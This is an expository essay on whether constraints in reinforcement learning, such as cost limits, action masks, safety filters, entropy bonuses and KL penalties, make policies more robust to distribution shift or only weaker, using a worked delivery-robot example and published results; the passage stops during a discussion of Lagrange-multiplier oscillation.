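# Do constraints during reinforcement learning make policies more robust or just weaker?

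## What counts as a constraint, and what robust and weak mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models, and they usually restrict the learner in some way. They may limit the harm a robot can cause, block illegal moves in a game, or penalize a language model for drifting from its starting version. These restrictions, or constraints, are mostly meant to improve safety and keep training stable. But they also change what the program learns, and researchers disagree about whether that change helps it behave better in new conditions or only reduces what it can do.

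The program acts through a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each action, the environment sends back a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward over an *episode*, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. During training, the policy repeatedly tries actions, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that led to high returns and lowers the rest. Nobody shows the learner the right action. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) noted that deep reinforcement learning usually lets the learner explore any behavior,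 so long as performance improves. This is harmless in a video game, but it is unacceptable when the learner controls an industrial arm with people standing next to it.

For example, a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The short route gives a reward of 10, or −20 if the robot slips. The long route always gives 8. During training the robot slips on 1% of its short trips, so the short route averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and unconstrained training produces a policy that takes it.

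A designer can constrain any of four things: the objective that training maximizes, the actions available to the policy, the probabilities the policy gives to those actions, or the conditions it trains under.

### Constraints in the objective

The standard form here is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a second signal, the *cost*, which counts harm or violations, and a ceiling on the expected total of that signal, the *cost limit* d. The learner then looks for the highest return among the policies that respect the limit:

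$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad \text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$ is the expected return of the policy π, where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum with the cost $c_t$ in place of the reward. If each slip costs 1 and the limit is zero, only the long route is permitted. The short route is then a tempting policy, the term Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) use in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* for a policy that earns more than the best permitted policy but breaks the constraint. If no tempting policy exists, the constraint has no effect, because maximizing reward alone already leads to a permitted policy.

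The limit applies to an average, so a limit of 0.005 slips per trip still lets the robot fall once in 200 trips. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to CMDPs because a system can stay within its limit and still suffer a rare catastrophe.

Most algorithms do not enforce the limit directly. They turn it into a price, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and solve

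$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[\,J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\,\big]$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the policy's half of this problem by training on the reward minus λ times the cost. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) describe alternating between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and to fall otherwise. A fixed penalty, the older and simpler method, is the special case in which λ stays constant.

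The difference between a limit and a fixed penalty is easy to underestimate. On the short route, the robot's average penalty is 0.01λ per trip, where λ is the penalty per slip, so the short route scores higher than the long one until λ reaches 170. If a designer fixes λ at 100, ten times the reward for a delivery, the robot still takes the short route, but at 200 it switches to the long one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object more generally that a penalty weight sets the trade-off between violations and the objective without specifying the level of violations that will result. In their example, which comes from network compression rather than reinforcement learning, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that brought a network to the required size. They accept penalties for soft preferences but object to using them for requirements that nobody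 meant to trade away.

Some limits have no equivalent penalty. If the cap is 0.005 slips per trip, the robot's best permitted policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin, which earns 8.85. The short route is best when the penalty is below 170 per slip, the long route is best above 170, and every mixture ties at exactly 170, so no fixed penalty singles out the coin toss. This is consistent with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proved, for a general class of policies, that the constrained problem and its penalized version have the same best value. At a penalty of 170, both have a value of 8.85. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition for this equality, Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly under the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*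 overstates the theorem by reading it as a guarantee that the method converges to the optimal policy, because matching the best value doesn't ensure finding the policy that achieves it within the limit.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues had already given a counterexample in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. They proved that continually adjusting the multiplier produces behavior that meets the limits over the long run, although the policy at any given moment may not. The delivery robot would switch between routes as the multiplier crossed 170, and its final route would depend on when training stopped. To address this, they give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep adjusting the multiplier during deployment.

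Although a cost limit is formally a constraint, training only pushes the policy toward it with a penalty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies these methods as soft constraints. The learner can still try any action, is often unsafe early in training, and has no formal safety guarantee afterwards.

### Constraints on the available actions

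An *action mask* lists the forbidden actions in each state and sets their probability to zero before the policy chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions. The network gives all four the same score, so each has a 25% chance of being chosen. The mask replaces the third action's score with a very large negative number, which reduces its chance to almost zero and raises the others to about 33% each. The mask also keeps training from changing the network's original score for the forbidden action, because the update to that score is zero.

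A mask is a hard limit because the agent can't take a masked action, however large the reward. Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties for invalid actions in a small strategy game where the agent harvests resources. Masked agents reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. Penalized agents could manage the smallest map, but on the three larger ones they never averaged more than 1, whatever the size of the penalty. On the largest map, a unit picked at random was a valid choice only about 0.3% of the time, and the penalized agents hardly ever reached a reward. The comparison favors masks because the game ignores invalid actions anyway, so masking them removes nothing useful, whereas forbidding the robot's short route removes an action that would have helped it.

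A *safety filter*, or shield, checks each action the policy proposes before it is executed and replaces it if it is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish filters that substitute some safe action, perhaps from a backup controller, from those that project the proposed action onto the nearest safe one. The filter usually overestimates the set of states the system could reach after an action, and accepts the action only if all of those states are safe and leave a safe way to continue. It therefore rejects some safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one.

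That guarantee is a hard limit, but it holds only if the filter's model covers what the real system can do. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that steps in only when an action would take the system out of the largest region where it can stay safe indefinitely. Any stricter filter also blocks actions the policy could have taken safely.

### Constraints on probabilities and on training conditions

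An *entropy bonus* pays the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot's best policy takes the short route on about 85% of trips and the long route on the other 15%, although the long route earns less. A *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

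$$J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}$$

with the divergence averaged over the states the policy visits, and β the price of drift. If the reference policy treats all actions alike, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus come to the same thing.

Both are penalties that a large enough reward can outweigh. But as the reference probability of an action approaches zero, the KL penalty for using that action regularly grows without bound, so in practice the policy cannot take up behavior that the reference model almost never shows. Many algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization, also limit how far the policy moves in one update. This limit applies to the distance from the latest policy, not from a fixed reference, so the policy can still move a long way over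 many updates.

A *curriculum* restricts which tasks, environments or actions the learner meets, and in what order. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode, so that the policy has to cope with a family of levels and cannot memorize one. Choosing the levels is a constraint because it sets a hard limit on experience: the policy gets no practice in anything the designer leaves out. It does not limit or penalize what the policy may do. The robot that trains only in dry weather is under a curriculum of this kind, even if nobody intended one.

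### Three tests of robustness

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a policy is trained in and the conditions it is used in, such as a wet road, a heavier load, or a patient who responds to insulin differently from any patient in the simulator. "Robust" can then mean at least three things.

"Robust" can mean that a policy still earns a high return after conditions shift. Which policy counts as most robust depends on whether one measures the return after the shift or how far it fell. A policy that does nothing and scores zero everywhere never falls, so measuring the fall makes the weakest policy also the most robust. Andam and colleagues study a version of this test in which an adversary slightly distorts what the policy observes. Much of their theory bounds the gap between normal and worst-case return, which a policy could close completely by ignoring its observations.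 Their constraint is less open to this problem because it requires the worst-case return itself to stay above a floor.

Robustness can also mean that the policy still respects its constraint after the shift. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) study this as a separate question and point out that earlier work on shifts mostly measured reward. A policy can maintain its return but become unsafe, for instance by continuing to take a high-reward action that has become riskier.

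"Robust" can also mean that the policy behaves well once the constraint is gone. Masks and filters act when the policy chooses an action, so an engineer can switch them off after training, or a new setting may not support them. Cost limits, KL penalties and entropy bonuses act only through training, so removing them means training the policy further without them.

### Two kinds of weakness

The most obvious kind of weakness is a lower return in the training conditions. It is visible in the training curves, and a designer may knowingly accept it in exchange for safety.

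A missing ability is harder to see. The constraint may have kept the policy from practicing a skill and so from learning it, or the policy may have lost a skill that the model had before reinforcement learning. Training returns can look perfect in either case because training never required the skill. The gap appears only when conditions change and the missing skill would have helped.

### The two routes after a shift

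The robot's policies do well or badly depending on the test. The table gives each finished policy's average return per trip, measured with no further learning.

| Policy | 1% slips (training) | 10% slips | 1% slips, long route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: always the short route | 9.7 | 7 | 9.7 |
| Cap of zero slips: always the long route | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.005 slips per trip: coin toss | 8.85 | 7.5 | 4.85 |

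In training, the zero cap lowers the robot's reward by 1.7 per trip, so the constrained policy looks weaker if judged only there. When rain raises the slip rate to 10%, the same policy earns 1 more per trip than the unconstrained one. The constrained policy is safer whether the shift is mild or harsh, but it earns more only when the slip rate exceeds one in fifteen, about 6.7%. If a landslide closes the long route instead, the constrained policy earns nothing because it has learned only that route, while the unconstrained policy is unaffected.

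When the slip rate on the risky route rises to 10%, the coin-toss policy gets more reward than the unconstrained policy but breaks its constraint, slipping on 5% of its trips, ten times its cap.

Policies that behave identically under their constraints can behave differently once the constraints are removed. Suppose the designer had enforced the long route by masking the short one. The long route would be the only action left, so it would have probability 1 whatever the routes' scores were, and training would never change those scores. If the scores started out equal, the robot would pick either route with equal probability once the mask was removed. A robot that learned the long route under a cost cap, however, has tried the short route, and its scores reflect the slips.

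This table can support any of the three main views of constraints. The first is that constraints make policies more robust, because a policy that had to give up risky gains in training depends less on conditions staying the same. The second is that constraints make policies weaker, because they take away return and practice, and what looks like robustness is a narrower range of behavior. The third is that constrained policies are fragile at the imposed limit, because reward pushes them right up to it and a small change in conditions then takes them past it.

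To tell whether a constraint makes a policy more robust or just weaker, one has to train the same learner with and without the constraint, expose both policies to the same shift, and record each policy's return and violations. If the constrained policy gets a higher return than the unconstrained one after the shift and still keeps its limit, that supports the claim of robustness. If it gets a lower return both before and after the shift, or fails at something the unconstrained policy can do, it is weaker. If it kept its limit in training but breaks it after a modest shift, its compliance with the limit is not robust.

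## The view that constraints make policies more robust

Unconstrained training makes any behavior that led to a high return more likely, even if it worked only because of an accident of the training environment. A simulator may let a robot's foot grip a surface that is slippery in reality, or the shortest path across a room may be clear only because nobody put furniture there. On this view, constraints make policies more robust by ruling out such behavior or reducing its reward. The delivery robot example fits this view because the policy that gave up the risky short route received more reward in the rain.

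A version of this idea has been proven in statistics. Statisticians often add a penalty, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data. For some standard methods, such as logistic regression, fitting with this penalty amounts to preparing for the worst case over a range of errors in the data. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) cites these results as the model for its work on which penalties protect against which changes in reinforcement learning.

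### What an entropy bonus protects against

The best-known answer concerns the entropy bonus. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and ln 2, about 0.69, for a coin toss. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]$$

where p stands for the *dynamics*, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and α is the weight on entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective also prepares a policy for certain changes in the reward and the dynamics. Their theorems set α to 1.

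For rewards, they imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then replaces the training reward r with a worse one, $\tilde r$. The adversary has a budget ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log\sum_{a}\exp\big(r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Because of the exponential, a deep cut to the reward of any single action quickly uses up the adversary's budget. By the theorem, the lowest return the adversary can force equals the policy's original return plus its entropy, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. So the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy also has the best worst-case return.

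The proof first replaces the adversary's budget with a weighted penalty, much as a Lagrange multiplier does with a constraint. When the weight is 1, the adversary's best choice is $\tilde r = r-\log\pi(a|s)$, again up to a constant. The added term $-\log\pi(a|s)$ is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, and its average over the policy's actions is the entropy.

The delivery robot example shows the size of this protection. Each route's reward is its average, 9.7 for the short route and 8 for the other, and the adversary has a budget of ln 2, the smallest that allows the original rewards. The adversary can reduce the return of a robot that always takes the short route to 9.01 per trip. A robot trained with an entropy bonus of weight 1 takes the short route on 85% of trips, and its worst case is 9.17. However, its return in training is lower, at 9.44 compared with 9.7.

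The rain raised the slip rate to 10%, a change that would take about four times this adversary's budget. In the rain, the entropy-trained robot averages 7.15, barely more than the unconstrained robot's 7 and well below the 8 that the robot with a cap of zero slips earned.

### Changes in the dynamics

Most of the shifts that worry engineers, such as a wet floor or a heavier load, change the dynamics. Here Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee is weaker. It is only a lower bound, and it applies only if training uses a different, pessimistic reward. For an episode of T steps,

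$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(s'|s,a),\qquad \min_{\tilde p}J_{\text{ent}}(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\big(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi;p,\bar r)\big)$$

where the adversary now picks altered dynamics $\tilde p$. The logarithm makes a rise in reward from 1 to 2 worth as much as a rise from 10 to 20, so occasional jackpots count for less. The entropy term in $\bar r$ pays the policy for visiting states whose outcomes are already random in training, because an adversary has less to exploit there. If every state is equally noisy, this term is constant and the designer can drop it. Otherwise computing it takes some knowledge of the dynamics. The original reward must also be positive, so a designer would have to shift the delivery robot's −20 for a slip.

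The derivation converts a change in dynamics into a change in reward:

1. Take the logarithm of the return under the altered dynamics, and rewrite it as an average over the training dynamics in which each transition has the weight $\tilde p/p$.
2. Apply Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The altered dynamics now appear as an extra reward of $\log\tilde p-\log p$ at each step.
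3. Solve the adversary's problem as in the reward theorem, which produces the entropy term.

The result is only a lower bound on worst-case performance because the middle step uses an inequality. Raising the bound raises the guaranteed minimum, but a policy with a higher bound can still perform worse in its worst case than another policy does in its own.

The pessimistic reward is important because, as Eysenbach and Levine state, entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Most engineers train on the ordinary reward, r. If the noise is the same everywhere, they get the guarantee for a task whose reward is e^(Tr), where T is the number of steps in an episode. Few designers would choose that reward, since in an episode of 100 steps, raising r by 0.01 multiplies e^(Tr) by e, or about 2.7.

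When the actions are discrete, the adversary's budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so a policy with more varied actions tolerates more change. The adversary can use this budget to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The lower bound is zero for a policy that always takes the same action. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a designer who wants more tolerance should raise α.

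Their appendix complicates this advice by showing that, for a fixed training reward, raising α shrinks the set of altered rewards that the policy tolerates. A heavier bonus raises the score that the theorem guarantees, so fewer altered rewards are high enough to reach it. They add that more tolerance isn't always desirable, because a policy that is robust to everything often does nothing.

The budget also excludes some ordinary disturbances. In a worked example with simple linear dynamics, the adversary can shift each next state by a limited distance, but only if it also makes the outcome noisier. The same shift without added noise would exceed any finite budget. So would any change that makes a previously likely transition impossible, as a wall or a landslide does. Read literally, the dynamics theorem does not cover a solid obstacle in the policy's path.

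### Obstacles that appear only at test

Eysenbach and Levine's best-known experiment nevertheless uses obstacles. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, then was tested with three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway between the puck and the goal. The experiment compared two policies trained with the same code, one with an entropy weight of 0.01 and the other with 0.00001, over 100 episodes of 100 steps each. The policy with the lower weight had learned a single route, so it nearly always hit the blocks and rarely reached the goal. The policy with the higher weight had learned many routes, some of which still worked, and it reached the goal in a large fraction of trials.

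In a blog post also called *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach (2021) gives two informal explanations for results like this. A policy that acts partly at random practices recovering from its own disturbances, and it learns several ways to do the task. The second explanation accounts for the pushing result better than the theorem does.

In a second test, the robot had to insert a peg in a hole, and the experimenters searched for the hole position where each policy did worst. When the hole moved by up to 1 cm, both policies always succeeded. When it moved by up to 2 cm, the policy trained with the bonus succeeded in 95% of trials and the standard one almost never did. Neither succeeded with larger shifts.

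Eysenbach and Levine warn that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy weights. Policies trained with several different weights all did well when the puck was undisturbed, but only the one with the largest weight coped with bigger knocks to the puck 20 steps into an episode. How large the weight must be depends on the scale of the reward. It was 0.01 in the pushing task and 10 in a task where a robot presses a button, so an engineer can't copy the value from one task to another.

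In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start and a new L-shaped obstacle at test, adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not give the same benefit as entropy training. The noise got the policy around the obstacle but also sent it into the penalized regions. The entropy-trained policy moved precisely near those regions and varied its path later, and it often got around the obstacle.

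These experiments come close to the comparison the question calls for. They support the first view when robustness is measured by return after a shift, at least on small simulated tasks. They don't test whether policies stay within a safety limit, since none of the tasks had one.

One of the tests is weaker evidence than it looks. On four standard control tasks, Eysenbach and Levine scored policies on the worst-case reward from their theorem, and only the policies from entropy training did well. But that reward is r − log π, so its average is the return plus the entropy, which only those policies were trained to maximize.

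### Why uncertain dynamics need a second penalty

Derman and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. They begin with the errors a designer wants to survive and derive the penalty that matches them exactly. Suppose the true reward in each state may lie anywhere within a distance $\rho_r$ of the assumed one, and the true transition probabilities within a distance $\rho_P$. The worst-case value of a policy then follows from the ordinary calculation with two amounts subtracted in each state:

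$$\rho_r\,\|\pi_s\|\;+\;\gamma\,\rho_P\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$$

Here $\|\pi_s\|$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. It is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so spreading out the probability lowers the penalty. The other factor, $\|v\|$, is the size of the value function, which gives the expected future return from each state.

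The reward penalty depends only on the policy, and Derman and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind are equivalent to uncertainty about the reward. Examples include the KL penalty used to train language models and the entropy bonus. Uncertainty about the dynamics adds the term with $\|v\|$, because an error about where an action leads matters more when more future return is at stake. A penalty on the policy alone doesn't account for how much return is at stake. The method is called "twice regularized" because it penalizes both the policy and the value function.

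This is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's claim that an entropy bonus protects against changed dynamics, though the two seem to conflict and Derman and colleagues call the link weak and limited to specific sets of changes. Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee for changed dynamics is only a lower bound, and it requires a modified reward that generally includes a term for the randomness of the dynamics. An engineer who adds an entropy bonus to an unmodified reward therefore gets an exact guarantee against errors in the reward, but for changes in the dynamics gets at best a lower bound for a different task.

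The exact guarantee also holds only in a narrow range. For the method to converge, $\rho_P$ must stay below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$, where |S| is the number of states. With γ at 0.99 and 100 states, that limit is about 0.001.

The method does save computing time. On a small maze, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the two penalties and 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method that solves a worst-case problem at every step, and both produced the same values. Derman and colleagues also tested robustness directly. In a grid world where a rover can take a shorter path with a higher risk of hitting rocks, they trained policies without random movements and then added them at test. The penalized policy lost less than the ordinary one and about as little as the standard robust one. On three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they changed physical properties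 like gravity after training. The penalized policies again held up better than the ordinary ones, except when the mass of the pole changed, where all did about equally well. The penalized policies had also learned the training task at least as well, so the added robustness did not visibly reduce their return.

Whether the theorem explains these gains is less clear. The control experiments used the same $\rho_r$ and $\rho_P$ for every state and action, so each update subtracted the same amount from the estimated value of every action, like a fixed penalty per step. Such a penalty favors one action over another only if they lead to episodes of different lengths. Some of the improvement may come from how the penalty affects learning rather than from protection against the worst case.

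### Physical limits on walking robots

Research on legged robots tests constraints in a more practical setting, with limits on torque, joint angles and foot movement. Engineers usually train walking policies in simulation and discourage dangerous motion with extra reward terms, whose weights they have to tune. A limit in physical units is easier to carry over to the real robot. If a motor can tolerate 20 newton-meters, that limit stays the same however inaccurate the simulator is, whereas a penalty weight that worked in simulation may be too small on the real robot.

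*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits *Not Only Rewards but Also Constraints*, by Kim and colleagues, with showing that constraints in training improve safety and greatly simplify reward design. It also discusses *Constraints as Terminations* (2024), which makes breaking a limit a condition for ending the episode. The robot then loses the reward it could still have earned, so the limit acts as a penalty and the robot can still break it.

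Wang and colleagues' own design uses hard limits. Their six-legged robot has 18 joints and weighs about 30 kg. The policy proposes joint positions, and a separate controller, the "follower", calculates the torques that come closest to achieving those positions within the limits. The follower gives top priority to the laws of motion and the torque and joint limits, then to following the policy, and last to preventing slips and steadying the body. During training it enforces little beyond the torque limits, and the engineers add the rest when they deploy the robot.

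They compared this system with three others in a different simulator from the one used for training. Each system made ten attempts on a 20-degree slope and ten on stairs. The table lists the number of slips over 4 cm, collisions between joints, and torques above 20 newton-meters.

| Controller | Top speed (m/s) | Stairs climbed | Slips | Collisions | Excess torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based control, no learning | 1.8 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
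| Basic reinforcement learning, unconstrained | 2.2 | none | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Adaptive reinforcement learning, unconstrained | 2.4 | all | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning with constrained follower | 2.3 | all | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The constrained system had 3 hazardous events, compared with 14 for each of the unconstrained learners, and its top speed was only 0.1 m/s below that of the fastest system. This suggests robustness without much weakness, though the constraints may not explain all of the difference, because the systems differed in other ways too. The basic learner lacked the training method that helps a policy infer the terrain from its recent movements, and the adaptive learner had its own rewards and observations. The absence of excess torque is also partly built in, because the follower caps torque directly.

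A test on the physical robot kept the policy fixed and changed only the follower. The robot walked with wrapped feet on oily plastic film. With the constrained follower, it reached its target speed of 1 m/s within 0.3 seconds, without collisions or excess torque. With a simple follower without constraints, it took one second to reach that speed, then slipped badly, exceeded the torque limit and hit its own joints. The comparison favored the constrained follower, since the policy had trained with it.

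The cleanest comparison varied one limit at a time, again with a fixed policy. On the slippery surface, the feet slipped less and the steps became longer when the follower assumed less friction. Without a limit on the hip joint, the hip ran into its mechanical stops. A moderate limit prevented this, but too tight a limit kept the robot from reaching its target speed. So a limit can protect the robot or weaken it, depending on how tight it is.

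These single-limit tests changed the constraint during deployment, not training, so they show that a good controller makes a given policy safer, but not that learning under constraints produced a more robust policy. The training also included domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics, and seven weighted reward terms, either of which could account for the robot's success on ice, sand and deep snow. Isolating the constraint's effect would require training the policy with and without the torque limits, keeping the rewards and randomization the same, and testing both versions with the same follower. Wang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

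### How far the theorems reach

The main objection to this view is that its proofs cover particular disturbances and soft penalties, while many constraints in use are hard limits. The reward theorem assumes that the policy gives every action some probability, which an action mask prevents. If the delivery robot has two routes and a mask removes one, the policy's entropy is zero and so is the guaranteed budget. The pushing robot succeeded despite the new blocks because it had practiced many routes, and a hard limit can remove routes. The entropy results therefore can't be used to defend masks or filters, and the reasoning behind them may count against a mask that leaves only one way to do the task.

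Cost limits fare better. A short calculation with Derman and colleagues' reward theorem shows that subtracting λ from the reward for each slip is the same as preparing for the worst case over all rewards in which the penalty for a slip is up to λ larger than the designer assumed. At λ = 200, the delivery robot takes the long route, which is the right choice even if the correct penalty is 220 instead of 20. A cap of zero slips protects against a slip penalty of any size. This is a real form of robustness, but it covers only the harm that the cost signal measures, and it does not help a robot whose long route is closed.

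Later work has found a serious drawback even with the entropy bonus. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with one important decision. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where the policy earns 1 if its next action is between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. A positive number leads to a bad state, where every action loses 1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

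With an entropy weight of 1, the bad state scores higher than the good one. In the bad state, the policy can act completely at random, which adds an entropy bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, and brings the total to about −0.3. In the good state, it must keep its actions within a tenth of the range. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, and here it is ln 0.2, or −1.6, which brings the total to about −0.6. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard entropy-based algorithm and the one used in the pushing experiment, learned to enter the bad state. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues use as the comparison without entropy maximization, learned to enter the good one.

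More exploration wouldn't help, because the bad choice is optimal once entropy counts as reward. Zhang and colleagues proved that one can add such traps to any task with continuous actions, making the entropy-maximizing policy as bad as the worst policy without changing the policy that is best under the original reward. Since the proof relies on specially constructed tasks, they also tested realistic ones. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which demand precise actions at critical moments. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to find its way around a wall.

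SAC and PPO differ in other ways too, so Zhang and colleagues also modified SAC to ignore entropy wherever it strongly distorted the estimated value of actions. The modified version steered the vehicle back onto its path and kept the quadrotor in the air, which suggests that the entropy bonus was a cause of the failures.

These experiments measured how well each algorithm learned its training task, not how well its policy handled a shift, so they don't refute the results with the blocks and the peg. They do complicate the advice to use a large entropy weight, because a designer who raises the weight to make a policy tolerate disturbances may get one that never learns the precise actions its task requires. In the example with the good and bad states, the trap disappears once the weight falls below about 0.86.

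## The view that constraints make policies weaker

Engineers who add a constraint usually expect to pay for it in reward. The argument for this expectation has three premises:

1. The policies that satisfy a constraint are a subset of all policies, so in training conditions the best permitted policy can't earn more than the best policy overall.
2. A constrained learner tries fewer actions and visits fewer states, so it may never find useful behavior.
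3. A learner that must raise reward and hold down cost at the same time trains less stably than a learner with one goal.

Researchers make related complaints about KL penalties that block learning, about penalties for invalid actions, and about adversarial training, which can lower return in normal conditions.

The subset premise is mathematical. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the permitted policies $\Pi_C$ as the members of the full set Π whose expected cost stays within the limit. It follows that

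$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}J(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)$$

because the maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over the whole set. The two sides are equal if some best policy already respects the limit, which means there is no tempting policy.

The size of the gap is an empirical matter. At the best permitted policy, the Lagrange multiplier measures the extra return per unit of additional allowed cost. For the delivery robot the multiplier is 170 per slip, so raising the cap from zero to 0.005 slips per trip increases its return by 170 × 0.005 = 0.85, from 8 to 8.85. The multiplier varies a lot between tasks. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), changing the cost limit made little difference in most tasks where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, but clearly mattered in navigation tasks.

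We can't use the subset premise to predict how a trained policy will perform in new conditions, because J is the return in the training environment. The delivery robot with a cap of zero slips earned less than the unconstrained one on a dry road but more in the rain. The best policy for rain still earns at least as much as the best permitted policy for rain, but neither robot trained in the rain. So the premise implies that constraints can't raise the best achievable training return, but it doesn't imply that the constrained policy is less robust.

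The premise is also about the best possible policies, which training often fails to find. A constraint that steers the search away from useless behavior can lead to a better policy than training without it. The premises about exploration and stability are therefore empirical, and can hold for some tasks or algorithms but not others.

### Return and cost on Safety Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks released in 2023. In its velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In its navigation tasks, a robot drives to a goal or presses a button while avoiding hazards. Researchers usually allow a total cost of 25 per episode. A navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step in violation typically adds 1 to the total, so the robot is allowed to break the rule on about 2.5% of steps.

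In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) trained their learner with and without its safety mechanism on ten of these tasks. They used a limit of 25 and repeated training with six random seeds. The version trained on reward alone earned high returns, but generally with severe violations. The constrained version had far fewer violations and kept its returns competitive, especially in navigation. On HalfCheetah, a velocity task, it had the lowest cost of the four constrained variants they compared but gave up some return.

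Hazra and colleagues also used a limit of 25 and saw a similar trade-off among constrained algorithms. On two velocity tasks, two older algorithms got higher returns than their new one but struggled to find any policy within the limit. The new algorithm has a setting that controls how strongly it rewards staying under the limit. At 0.1, the running robots got higher returns but often broke the limit. At 0.5, they stayed within it and still got a reasonable return.

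*CRAX* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark with eight environments, each at three levels, and tests algorithms on ten seeds with a limit of 25. PPO trained on reward alone stayed within the limit in two of the eight environments at Level 1, one at Level 2 and none at Level 3. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was the only method that stayed within the limit in every environment at Levels 2 and 3. In two cases, plain PPO had the highest return of all the methods that stayed within the limit, so the constraint had no visible benefit there.

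These results show that reward-only learners often get higher returns, at least partly by breaking the rule. An engineer who needs the robot to keep the rule can't use the return gained by breaking it. A better test of whether constrained training produces weak policies is to compare them with the best policy that keeps the rule. Constrained learners often fall short of that policy too, usually because of the training method.

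### When the multiplier overshoots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that training with a Lagrange multiplier can oscillate. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, explain that once the policy complies with the limit, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the updates again, and the policy drifts back over the limit. They suspect a second cause. The learner gathers much of its experience outside the safe region or near its edge, so its estimates of future reward may be unreliable inside it.

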